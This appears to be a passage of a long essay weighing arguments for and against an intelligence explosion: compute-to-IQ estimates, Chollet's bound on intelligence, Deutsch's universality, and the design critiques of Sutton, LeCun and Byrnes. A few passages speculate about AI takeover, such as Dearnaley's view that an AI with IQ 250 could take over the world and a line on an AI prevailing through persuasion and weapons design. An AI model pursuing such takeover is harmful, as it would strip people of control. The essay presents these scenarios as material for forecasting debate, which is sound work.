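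Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are taken. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help for long, because the problems themselves become harder, whoever works on them.

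The eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity over 43 years is only about 7% a year, and chips kept improving on schedule because companies and governments spent more on research. If the number of AI researchers that developers can run grows anything like 25 times a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, it would easily outpace a 7% decline. The copies might duplicate each other's work, and ideas in AI might run out faster than ideas in chip-making. But a new kind of researcher can also find ideas that everyone else missed. Brunner and colleagues describe a "recent flood of AI-based mathematical breakthroughs" in fields that people had studied for decades.

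A single bottleneck can also hold up a whole process. If a program spends 90 seconds on work that engineers can speed up and 10 seconds on work they can't, it will always take at least 10 seconds. Thorstad expects something similar in AI research, because even very fast designers have to wait for mines, factories and power stations. This limit holds for a fixed process, but researchers can often rearrange a process to do less of the slow part. Bottlenecks also mostly affect how soon capability rises, so a project that waits ten years for a power station can still reach the same level.

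Physical limits could stop progress altogether. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them closer makes chips overheat, and that new factories cost billions of dollars. He took this as a warning that growth in AI would slow as well. By the DeepMind estimate, effective compute is still growing tenfold each year, because developers have spent more money and found better algorithms. But spending can't keep multiplying for decades, so this objection will probably get stronger.

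Training data may be a tighter limit than chips. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay from the effective altruism community, observes that an AI trained only on pictures of trees would never make progress in quantum physics, even with a hundred times the compute. Programs could teach themselves Go because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. A simulation of the real world contains only what its designers already knew, so new knowledge requires experiments, which take time. The essay puts AI's likely upper limit at the level of an extremely intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows. One reader agreed that growth would level off but expected it to do so far above human level, and the essay's five constraints don't rule that out.

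Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers would now be about 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which hardly anyone would claim. Together with the findings of Thompson and colleagues, this is strong evidence against proportional growth. Thorstad thinks the scaling laws for language models also fall short of what an intelligence explosion needs. But someone could accept all this and still expect superintelligence, if reaching it from human level takes a few tenfold increases in computing power rather than a few dozen.

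### How many IQ points a tenfold increase buys

In 2026 Roger Dearnaley tried to measure that distance in IQ points. He compared two kinds of curve. An AI's score on a typical benchmark rises from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude to two orders, or about one on average. Some IQ tests estimate a similar curve for each question, with people's chance of answering correctly typically rising from 10% to 90% over 25 to 70 or more IQ points, or about 50 on average. If the two curves measure the same thing, one order of magnitude of effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points.

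Dearnaley estimates that if each tenfold increase in computing power adds 50 IQ points, getting from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude more computing power and about nine orders of magnitude more training data. He calls the figure of 50 a guess and gives a range of 25 to 100. He also estimates that before growth runs into serious obstacles, better chips could add about five orders of magnitude, better algorithms perhaps five, and using more electricity a couple.

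| IQ points per order of magnitude | Orders needed for IQ 300 | Orders needed for IQ 1,000 | IQ reached after 12 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 36 | 400 |
| 50 | 4 | 18 | 700 |
| 100 | 2 | 9 | 1,300 |

The conclusion varies a good deal across his range. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 50 IQ points, IQ 1,000 is six orders of magnitude out of reach. If it adds 100 points, reaching IQ 1,000 takes only nine orders of magnitude, which better chips and algorithms could supply without extra electricity. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, that would take nine years, compared with 36 at the bottom of the range.

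Dearnaley expects AI systems of the early 2030s to have IQs of perhaps 300 to 500, unless AI greatly speeds up its own development. He describes such a system as far more intelligent than any human but "not exactly godlike". It would probably be strongest in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, and weaker in subjects like geology, where good new data is expensive. A computer that used the Sun's entire energy output would have about 25 orders of magnitude more computing power than today's chips, but he estimates that this would add only 1,000 to 1,500 IQ points. He thinks an IQ of around 2,000 may be physically impossible in the solar system.

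He is still worried, because he thinks a lead of 100 IQ points would let one side win a conflict reliably if it could choose the terms. An AI with an IQ of 250 might therefore be able to take over the world. At 50 points per order of magnitude, AI would gain 100 points in about two years. AI could therefore outmatch people quite soon, even if each further gain takes exponentially more computing power.

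IQ is an odd unit for measuring superintelligence. Traditional tests score people against each other, but there is nobody to compare with at an IQ of 1,000, which would be 60 standard deviations above the average. Dearnaley relies on a different kind of test, which ties the score to the chance of solving a problem. That scale is easier to extend, but good data on people stops at an IQ of about 145.

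Readers also objected that the way benchmarks are made determines the shape of their curves. Nobody releases a benchmark that existing models have already mastered, and benchmark makers choose questions hard enough to keep the test useful for a while. A fixed test also leaves less room for improvement as scores rise. One commenter thought the curves would look similar no matter how fast AI was improving. Dearnaley replied that the curves are symmetrical and about equally wide only when plotted against the logarithm of compute, which makes the logarithmic description the simplest.

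His reply is a reason to use a logarithmic scale, but it doesn't support the figure of 50. If a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard questions, raising the score from 10% to 90% takes more compute, so each tenfold increase in compute seems to add fewer IQ points. Dearnaley also compares whole benchmarks with single IQ questions. A single question would probably give a narrower curve than a mixed benchmark, so compute may add more IQ points than he thinks.

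The closest thing to a direct measurement suggests fewer IQ points per order of magnitude of effective compute. In the TrackingAI project, Maxim Lott gave AI models IQ questions that were not available online, and the best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026. That is 15 to 20 points a year, or roughly the same per order of magnitude, and at that rate IQ 1,000 would take 45 to 60 orders of magnitude. Dearnaley treats this rate as a lower bound, because AI systems find some questions much easier than people do and others much harder, which makes their total score rise slowly. A better test would measure how much effective compute it takes to move models from 10% to 90% on each unpublished IQ question. Dearnaley knows of nobody who has done this properly.

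## The case that intelligence has a bound or is not one quantity

Dearnaley's estimates for an IQ of 1,000 assume that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising. Critics dispute this in three ways. Some think that intelligence has an upper limit and that people are already near it. Others deny that minds can be ranked on one scale. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can already understand anything that anyone could explain. Writers often conflate these claims, but the first two are hard to reconcile, because it makes little sense to say that human minds are near the top if minds can't be ranked.

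### A rounder ball

In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, argued in a series of posts against the idea that future AI will have an IQ of 10,000. The economist Noah Smith quotes them in his newsletter, Noahpinion. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, because once the ball is nearly spherical, further improvement hardly matters.

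The ratio comes from a definition that Chollet proposed in 2019, on which intelligence is how efficiently a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Roughly, for each task,

intelligence = skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty term raises the score when the test differs a lot from the practice. The full measure is an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted toward the valuable ones. If two learners reach the same standard at a new game, one using 2 units of relevant information and the other 20, the first scores ten times higher. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 needed 45,000 years' worth of play to beat top human players, so it had great skill but a poor ratio of skill to experience. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

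This ratio plausibly has a maximum, because no learner can get more out of data than the data contain. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 can't know whether the next is 16 (doubling each time) or 14 (adding 2, then 4, then 6). Even the best possible learner could only assign the right probability to each answer.

Chollet's argument needs four premises:

1. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a learner turns information into skill.
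2. This efficiency has a maximum.
3. People are already close to the maximum, though Chollet grants that individuals aren't quite there.
4. People can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, by using tools.

The first premise is a choice of definition, and that definition leaves out much of what worries people about AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on rival definitions of human-level AI, points out that Chollet's measure compares how much data learners need, not how skilled they eventually become. A system could therefore be no more intelligent than a person by this measure and still be far better at almost everything.

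Theory supports the second premise. Genewein and colleagues call AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence. But people could be far below such a bound. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), which answered an earlier essay of Chollet's. He argued that a true conclusion doesn't excuse an invalid argument for it.

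### How close people are to the maximum

Chollet's best evidence for the third premise comes from his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, people score about 85%. This shows that people learn well from very few examples, but something else could still learn much better, because a test that ordinary people mostly pass can't measure how far ability extends above theirs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also warns that ARC may measure only a talent for one kind of puzzle.

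The writer Kevin Kelly asks in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on the blog The Technium, why human intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum. He argues that every physical quantity is finite, so reason probably is too. His argument is a reason to expect a limit, but not to expect it at the human level. Evolution gives some reason to think the limit is higher. People began building civilisations almost as soon, on an evolutionary timescale, as any species could, which suggests that human intelligence is closer to the minimum a civilisation needs than to the maximum possible.

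Towell accepts that people learn very efficiently, but only on the kinds of problems evolution prepared them for. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But that average includes worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, so the theorem doesn't rule out a learner that is good at nearly everything in a world as regular as ours.

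Chollet argues that human intelligence is specialised, and he has used examples that support this. People looking at a small map quickly find nearly the shortest route through all its points. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and practically unable to do it in four.

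A simulation shows why it matters so much where people are on the scale. In Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, artificial researchers test hypotheses one at a time, and a number β between 0 and 1 stands for their intelligence. With probability β, a researcher picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random and finds a useful one with probability *r*, the share of useful hypotheses in the pool. Its chance of a useful pick is therefore

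π = β + (1 − β)*r*

If a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, a researcher at β = 0.1 picks a useful one 19% of the time, one at β = 0.9 does so 91% of the time, and a perfect researcher (β = 1) always does. As useful hypotheses become rarer, a better researcher's advantage over a worse one approaches the ratio of their β values but never exceeds it. A perfect researcher is therefore at most ten times as fast as one at β = 0.1. In Luuk's simulations, raising β from 0.9 to 1 sped up progress by only 2% to 12%.

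The bound follows from treating intelligence as a probability, β, which can't exceed 1. Nobody has measured a person's β. If people are at 0.001 rather than 0.1, a researcher with a β of 1 could be up to a thousand times as fast as they are. In the simulations, a researcher at 0.9 finished 82 times as fast as one at 0.0009. Even a researcher with a β of 1 isn't the best possible mind, because it always takes the largest immediate gain, whereas a better planner would sometimes accept a smaller gain now to reach a larger one later.

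*Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that small advantages can have large effects, and this also holds when intelligence is near an upper bound. Suppose a plan has 500 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A planner who gets each step right 99% of the time completes the plan less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the plan works about 61% of the time.

### What a notebook can't do

Chollet's fourth premise is the least convincing. Towell argues that tools don't make up for a small working memory. A notebook can hold 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only seven or so at once, and a pattern across all 500 may not show up in any group of seven. For example, if 500 switches are each on or off at random, you can't learn anything about whether the total number switched on is odd by looking at seven of them. Someone who knows what to look for can count the switches with a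 pencil, so a small working memory mainly makes such patterns harder to discover.

Towell's real-world example is protein folding, where many building blocks all affect one another. People worked on it for decades with supercomputers before AlphaFold succeeded. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that people built and use. But if tools include AI systems that do the thinking, the premise that people with tools can match AI is trivially true and gives no reason to think that AI will stay close to human ability.

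### Minds in no particular order

The second argument, that intelligence is not one quantity, doesn't depend on intelligence having a limit. Kelly rejects the common picture of intelligence as a ladder, with small animals at the bottom, geniuses near the top, and AI climbing past them. He challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a blue whale. Zoologists have many measures of different kinds of animal thinking, but none that ranks all these species. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person.

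If Kelly is right, a rat isn't a person with less of everything, and an AI needn't pass through "rat-level" to reach "human-level". More compute might instead make a system extremely good at what a rat does well. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that there are very many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weight them, so any single score depends on arbitrary choices. For example, the Legg–Hutter score gives more weight to environments that short programs can describe.

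Predicting that intelligence will grow exponentially requires a way to order minds by intelligence. Without one, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis of a growth graph. The prediction also requires meaningful distances between minds, because an ordering can establish that one mind is more intelligent than another but not that it is twice as intelligent. If an AI improved tenfold each year at mathematics and not at all at driving, for example, it would be unclear how much its overall intelligence had grown.

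| Year | Mathematics | Driving | Average of the two | Weaker of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 50.5 | 1 |

The same machine can show explosive growth if you average its abilities, and none if you think a mind is only as general as its weakest ability. Kelly asked many AI experts for evidence that intelligence was growing exponentially, and they agreed that they had no measure of it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that progress comes in levels, each of which requires an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. That is a version of diminishing returns, and it only makes sense if there is a way to count the levels.

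The objection is much weaker against superintelligence itself. If one system beats another at every task that matters, it ranks higher however those tasks are weighted, as long as doing better at a task never lowers the total. Similarly, physical fitness has no single correct measure, but someone who is stronger, faster and has more endurance than you is fitter on any sensible measure. The DeepMind definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale either, because it compares a system with groups of experts task by task. But it doesn't provide a way to measure how far past the threshold for superintelligence a system is, or to rank two superintelligences that are better at different things.

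Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any AI system will be better than people at nearly everything. They expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with surprising failures in others, because AI systems work so differently from brains. Image classifiers, for example, make absurd mistakes when someone changes a picture in ways that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel attribute such blind spots to the difference in design and don't count them as proof of stupidity, since people fall for optical illusions.

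Kelly has a more general reason for the same doubt. He thinks the engineer's rule that nobody can optimise everything at once also applies to minds, so a general-purpose machine will lose to specialised ones. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also question whether people are truly general and want AI research to aim for specialisation.

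Trade-offs of this kind are strict only when resources are fixed. A system with ten times the compute can improve at many things at once, and it can run specialised programs when it needs them, as a person uses a calculator. It also needs to outperform only people, not the best possible specialist in every field. So far, AI systems seem to have had fewer blind spots over time. Smith observes in Noahpinion that people's remaining advantages tend to disappear almost as quickly as anyone identifies them.

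An AI might not need to be better than people at everything to outmatch them. People can cut down a forest even though squirrels are better at remembering acorns. Similarly, an AI with several serious weaknesses could still prevail if it were much better at the few things that decide a conflict, such as planning, persuasion and designing weapons.

### Anything that can be explained

Deutsch's argument is about what minds can understand, however quickly or efficiently they do it. He is best known for the idea of a universal quantum computer, which Barnum (2012), reviewing Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* in Physics Today, counts among his major and lasting contributions to science. Deutsch's view of minds also starts from computing:

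1. Thinking is a form of computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, if it has enough time and memory.
3. People can create new explanations, not just follow old ones, and nothing restricts this ability to particular subjects.
4. People can therefore understand anything that can be explained. Other minds can have more speed and memory, but people can get both from computers.

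*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answered that this "cannot be so", because people have extended their minds with pencil and paper for centuries. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people and human-level AI systems "have the same range".

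Deutsch's view counts against the rat-level claim and against any smooth path to greater intelligence. A rat can't create explanations, so on his view a machine has to make one large jump to get from a rat's level to ours. Adding hardware to a rat's way of thinking wouldn't necessarily produce that jump, and Deutsch thinks there is no higher kind of mind beyond ours.

One problem for Deutsch is saying at what IQ universality begins. Few people would expect everyone with an IQ of 70 to work out quantum mechanics, even with a laptop and unlimited time. If the threshold is 90, it is hard to explain why someone at 80 falls short, or why someone at 100 gains only speed. If there is no threshold and the ability comes in degrees, a machine could have more of it than any person.

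Deutsch answers that people differ in the knowledge and explanations they have acquired, not in their basic capacity, so everyone qualifies as universal. But then universality predicts very little about what anyone will achieve. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that he confuses what a mind can do in principle with how it performs in practice. Two universal computers can differ enormously in speed and memory. If one is a million times slower, a job that takes the fast one an hour takes the slow one 114 years. Physical computers also lack the unlimited memory that true universality requires.

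Someone can also carry out a computation without understanding it. A reader commenting on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* remembers knowing enough arithmetic in kindergarten to have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the "and", "or" and "not" operations from which engineers build computers. The child could then have carried out any computation, but would have had no idea what it was for. Rees was asking whether pencils and computers, which clearly extend what a person can calculate, also extend what the person can grasp.

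In Deutsch's defence, the LessWrong commenter alanf asks where a limit on understanding could come from if speed and memory don't impose one. One possible source is the number of ideas a person can relate at once. Deutsch would call that a memory limit and expect technology to remove it, perhaps by expanding the brain. But people without that limit would no longer be much like us, and until then machines would have an advantage.

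### Regularities too diffuse for people

Smith considered a similar bound a year before Chollet's posts. He suggested that people might already be near the best possible at a few things, such as drawing conclusions from sparse data. He also suggested that an AI might surpass the mathematician Terence Tao at mathematics but never become much better than a thoughtful person at choosing where to have lunch. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related claim about forecasting elections.

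But in Noahpinion, Smith also explains how machines could far surpass people even if they reason no better. The world may have regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", that are real enough to use but too complicated for a person to hold in mind or pass on to others. Linguists spent decades looking for simple principles behind human conversation and made little progress. Language models now converse fluently, although nobody can write down the rules they use. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air might be similar in being too complicated to describe with simple principles but still possible to predict.

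Chollet thinks groups of people with computers can make up for most of what an individual lacks. Smith replies that each member of a group has to notice part of a pattern and then compress it into words for the others. If the pattern doesn't break into parts that fit into words, adding people won't help, but a machine can work with the whole pattern.

Language is a strong example of a cloud law, and protein structure is probably another. The other proposed examples are guesses, and some may turn out to be chaotic. Cloud laws also show a gap in Deutsch's argument, which covers only what can be explained. A regularity with a billion relevant details might have no explanation short enough for anyone to understand, but a machine could still use it to build something that works.

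### Whether speed, memory and copies are enough

Suppose Chollet is right and no machine ever turns information into skill much more efficiently than people do. For tasks of a given difficulty, his formula rearranges to

skill = intelligence × (prior knowledge + experience)

A cap on intelligence therefore doesn't cap skill. A machine that turns information into skill at the same ratio as a person, but takes in a thousand times as much relevant information, could become up to a thousand times as skilled, until it runs out of new information or reaches the best possible performance on the task. Its memory limits how much of that information it can use together, and copies of it can apply the resulting skill in many places at once.

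Smith gives the example of Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chip-making machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody at the company knows the whole method, because it consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. An AI with sensors throughout a factory could collect such tricks, try out variations and keep the ones that work. It would need to handle an enormous amount of data, but it wouldn't need deeper insight than the people it watched.

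On Chollet's definition, such a machine would be about as intelligent as a person. It could still meet the DeepMind standard for superintelligence on problems that can be solved by thinking for longer, knowing more or dividing up the work. Bostrom would call it a speed or collective superintelligence. People who accept the bound therefore have almost as much reason to fear being outmatched by AI. The bound matters more to predictions of a godlike intelligence, because a machine that needs as much evidence as we do has to gather it from the world. Smith expects "another industrial revolution" from machines like these, as companies build more data centres and robots, but he doesn't expect economic output to "explode to infinity".

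## The case that design, not compute, sets the limit

Some people think minds far above ours are possible but doubt that more compute will turn today's AI into one. They think a system with the wrong design will stop improving no matter how much hardware it gets. Most of them have in mind large language models (LLMs), such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some expect a long plateau while researchers look for a better design, and others expect a sudden jump once someone finds it.

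### Sutton's squirrel

Rich Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, which many people cite in favour of scaling, but he thinks LLMs are a dead end. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that if we understood a squirrel we would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence", with language only a "small veneer" on top. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he gave language more weight, at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

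Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. They learn as a squirrel does, by trying things, seeing what happens and changing what they do. Sutton objects that an LLM learns what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen if it acted. LLMs also stop learning when their developers release them. People talk to them all day, but "their weights never change", as Sutton says (the weights are the parameters that training adjusts).

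Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think this matters because the world is far more complicated than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. No amount of training beforehand can teach a system the habits of one company's clients or the wear in one robot's motors. The world's complexity also counts against a godlike superintelligence. Javed points out that two equally complex systems could never fully model each other, so no single system could learn everything.

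Developers can't simply leave the learning switched on, because updating a whole network on one new example damages much of what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers it "totally curable". He would give every parameter its own learning speed, so that most of them barely change, and would keep adding new units with random settings so that the network never runs out of variety. Javed doubts that anyone could add these methods to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the start.

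If they are right, more hardware won't fix the flaw, but a new design might, and with little computing power. They aim for a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed admits that current memory chips would need more than that just to store the parameters.

Patel suggested that imitation could be the starting point, because a model that has read the internet gets some answers right, and developers can then train it by trial and error to get more right. Sutton replied that nothing in principle rules this out, but that researchers who start from human knowledge have always failed to get beyond it. Developers have gone ahead anyway, and according to the DeepMind report, the later stages of training, which often use trial and error on artificial tasks, have begun to take at least as much compute as text prediction. The claim that LLMs only mimic people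 is therefore less true than it was, though they still stop learning once they are in use.

Sutton thinks people differ from other animals only in degree, with large advantages from language and culture. If so, a machine that learned as a squirrel does might need little more than greater size and teaching to reach our level. Although he rejects the scaling of LLMs, his view of animals fits the rat-level claim better than Vinge's thought experiment about a fast dog does.

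Patel objected that no squirrel has gone to the moon. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that Arctic hunters could never have worked out how to catch and prepare a seal on their own and had to copy their elders. Sutton agreed about the hunters but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. The success of LLMs is a problem for Sutton's view, because they learned language and a good deal of mathematics without a squirrel's abilities.

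### LeCun's cat

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs the company AMI Labs. He told a Paris conference in July 2026 that machines can't do what a ten-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. His evidence, in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, is that nobody has built a household robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere. At Brown University in 2026, he called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

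He explains that text is easy because the list of words is finite, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next word. It can't do that for the next frame of a video, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10^24,000 possible versions. Much of the detail in a real scene is also unpredictable.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that an intelligent system has to discard the details it can't predict and work with what remains. For example, some planets seem to move backwards across the sky, which makes sense once you picture them and the Earth going round the Sun. His design, JEPA, learns a simplified description of a video and predicts how that description will change. He wants to build this into a "world model" that would predict the result of each action a machine might take, so that a robot could compare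 plans before moving.

LeCun also has an argument about data, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out:

- A large LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about a word long. At three bytes each, they come to nearly 100 terabytes.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes.

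A small child has therefore taken in as much raw data through its eyes as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

Gwern Branwen (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, finds such sums unconvincing. Most of what reaches the eye is repetition, and estimates of the information in a picture usually come to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Blind people often reason as well as anyone else, which would be odd if so much depended on the optic nerve. By 2024, models trained on text had also made robots better, but training on robot data had not improved performance on other tasks.

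This is a good reply to the arithmetic, though it doesn't show that text contains everything a robot needs. The arithmetic is also more about data than design. One reader of Language Log's *LLMs, cats, and fig trees* (2026) similarly objected that the main difference between cats and LLMs is that cats learn from the real world. If that is the problem, developers can train large models on more video.

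The most direct evidence for LeCun's view is a study that he and Randall Balestriero put online in October 2026. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, they report that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times larger. That would mean the right design and data matter more than a 660-fold difference in size. But it doesn't prove that the larger model has reached a limit, and some of the small model's advantage may have come from its data rather than its design.

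LeCun also co-wrote the 2026 paper against generality as a goal. In it, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are bad at chess but notice only how they compare with each other. Magnus Carlsen is better than other people, but cheap programs beat him. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected to LeCun's view that human intelligence isn't general. They argued, much as Deutsch does, that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have too little of these to handle more than a small fraction of the possible problems.

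Instead of generality, the paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to beat people at anything important they do and can also do useful things that they can't. The test would be how fast it learns. A machine that had learned to beat people at everything important would be close to most definitions of superintelligence, even if nobody called it general. LeCun says he has "no question" that machines will one day match people in every domain.

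LeCun expects this to take "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and the work of the whole scientific community, and he dismisses the idea that ten people working in secret could do it. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear.

### Byrnes's jump

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with LeCun that LLMs will never become superintelligent, but he does expect a superhuman AI to appear suddenly. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues roughly as follows:

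1. The human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, is more or less one learning method repeated in 100 million similar units. The plan for it fits in a small genome, and with no redesign it produced farming, computers and rockets.
2. There is therefore a fairly simple "core of intelligence", which LLMs lack and nobody has yet found.
3. A machine that had it would need very little compute. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed.
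4. Once such a machine did anything impressive, getting it to superintelligence would take very little extra research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years.
5. The whole change, from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, would take about two years at most and might happen within a single training run.

On Byrnes's highest figure, a team of fifteen could cross the gap in two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on LLMs, estimates that crossing the same gap will take millions of person-years.

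Fourth, Byrnes thinks LLMs became useful quickly because they copy what people have written, which also naturally limits them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. He gives the example of deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and invented one, which an LLM trained on text without grammar would not do.

A brain-like system would therefore look useless for a long time, and most of the research would be done before anyone noticed it. But whatever let it reach human level unaided would also take it past that level, as happened with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go from scratch.

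Byrnes denies that there is a smooth path from today's AI to superintelligence, but he predicts an outcome about as extreme as anyone's. He expects AI with the right design to become like a million "super-speed telepathic scaled-up John von Neumann clones", after the mathematician famous for his quickness. It could get there without improving its own design, because compute can provide more neurons, more speed and more copies. Byrnes expects that by the time the right design is found, the world will have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level systems. He thinks extra compute will add very little until then and an enormous amount afterwards, so progress would stall and then jump.

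Brains prove that a learning method like this exists, but not that it is easy to find. A short recipe can take a very long search, and evolution's took hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes accepts that finding the method may be hard. He compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize, and points out that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. Anthropic's 2026 proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers the original, shows that a long record of failure doesn't put a problem out of reach.

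His compute estimate is less certain because it depends on his interpretation of what brains compute, and nobody can check it until someone finds the method. If the method needed a giant data centre, far fewer groups could use it and other people would be more likely to have advance warning.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that sudden jumps are unlikely in general. If speed and copying are easy ways to gain ability, developers will use them early to make up for other weaknesses, so progress will be gradual. Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove, and he can't see what it would be.

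Slow feedback could be one limit. AlphaZero got a clear result after every game, but a system learning to run a company might wait years to find out whether a decision was good. A million fast minds could learn a lot from books and simulations in the meantime, so slow feedback is more likely to delay the jump beyond two years than to prevent it.

The history of neural networks partly supports both LeCun and Byrnes. LeCun stresses that deep learning took decades to become useful. But he also recalls that practically every phone's speech recogniser used it within eighteen months of the first papers showing that it improved recognition.

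### When memory replaces understanding

More hardware might even make one design problem worse, because a mind with ample memory has less need to compress what it knows into general concepts. Suppose a learner has to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Storing all 10,000 answers takes about 80,000 bits, so a learner with room for only 1,000 bits has to find the rule. One with room for a million can memorise every answer, get full marks, and then fail at three-digit numbers.

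Neil Lawrence, whose doubts about machine abstraction appear in the DeepMind report, thinks people are in the same position as the cramped learner. In his slides, Lawrence (2026) estimates that a person communicates at about 2,000 bits a minute and a machine at 600 billion. At those rates, a person would need about 570 years to communicate what a machine can send in a minute. The University of Cambridge's *Community Insights* sums up his view as people having great computing power but poor bandwidth. People have to condense their thoughts into ideas and stories to share them.

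But scarcity of memory and bandwidth can't fully explain why people form general theories, because a snail has far less of both and forms none. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that people became unusual by gaining capacity, which improved memory, attention and learning together.

Branwen's explanation of how networks find rules suggests more varied training material as a remedy. There are 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many for even an enormous memory to store.

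Branwen goes further and suggests that spare capacity could help a network find general solutions. Developers usually train networks in small steps on huge amounts of text. A much larger network, trained in big steps on a small, varied set of examples, might skip the solutions that rely on memorising and find a general one. Branwen suggests human brains may work like this but rates the idea as unlikely.

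The DeepMind report describes a related obstacle, the "Abstraction Barrier". LLMs learned concepts such as force and causality from human writing, and they may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. According to the report, a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity.

That is probably true, but no person did it from that starting point either. It took more than two centuries of new mathematics, instruments and measurements. A fairer test would let the model request observations, then check whether it came up with concepts that weren't in its training text.

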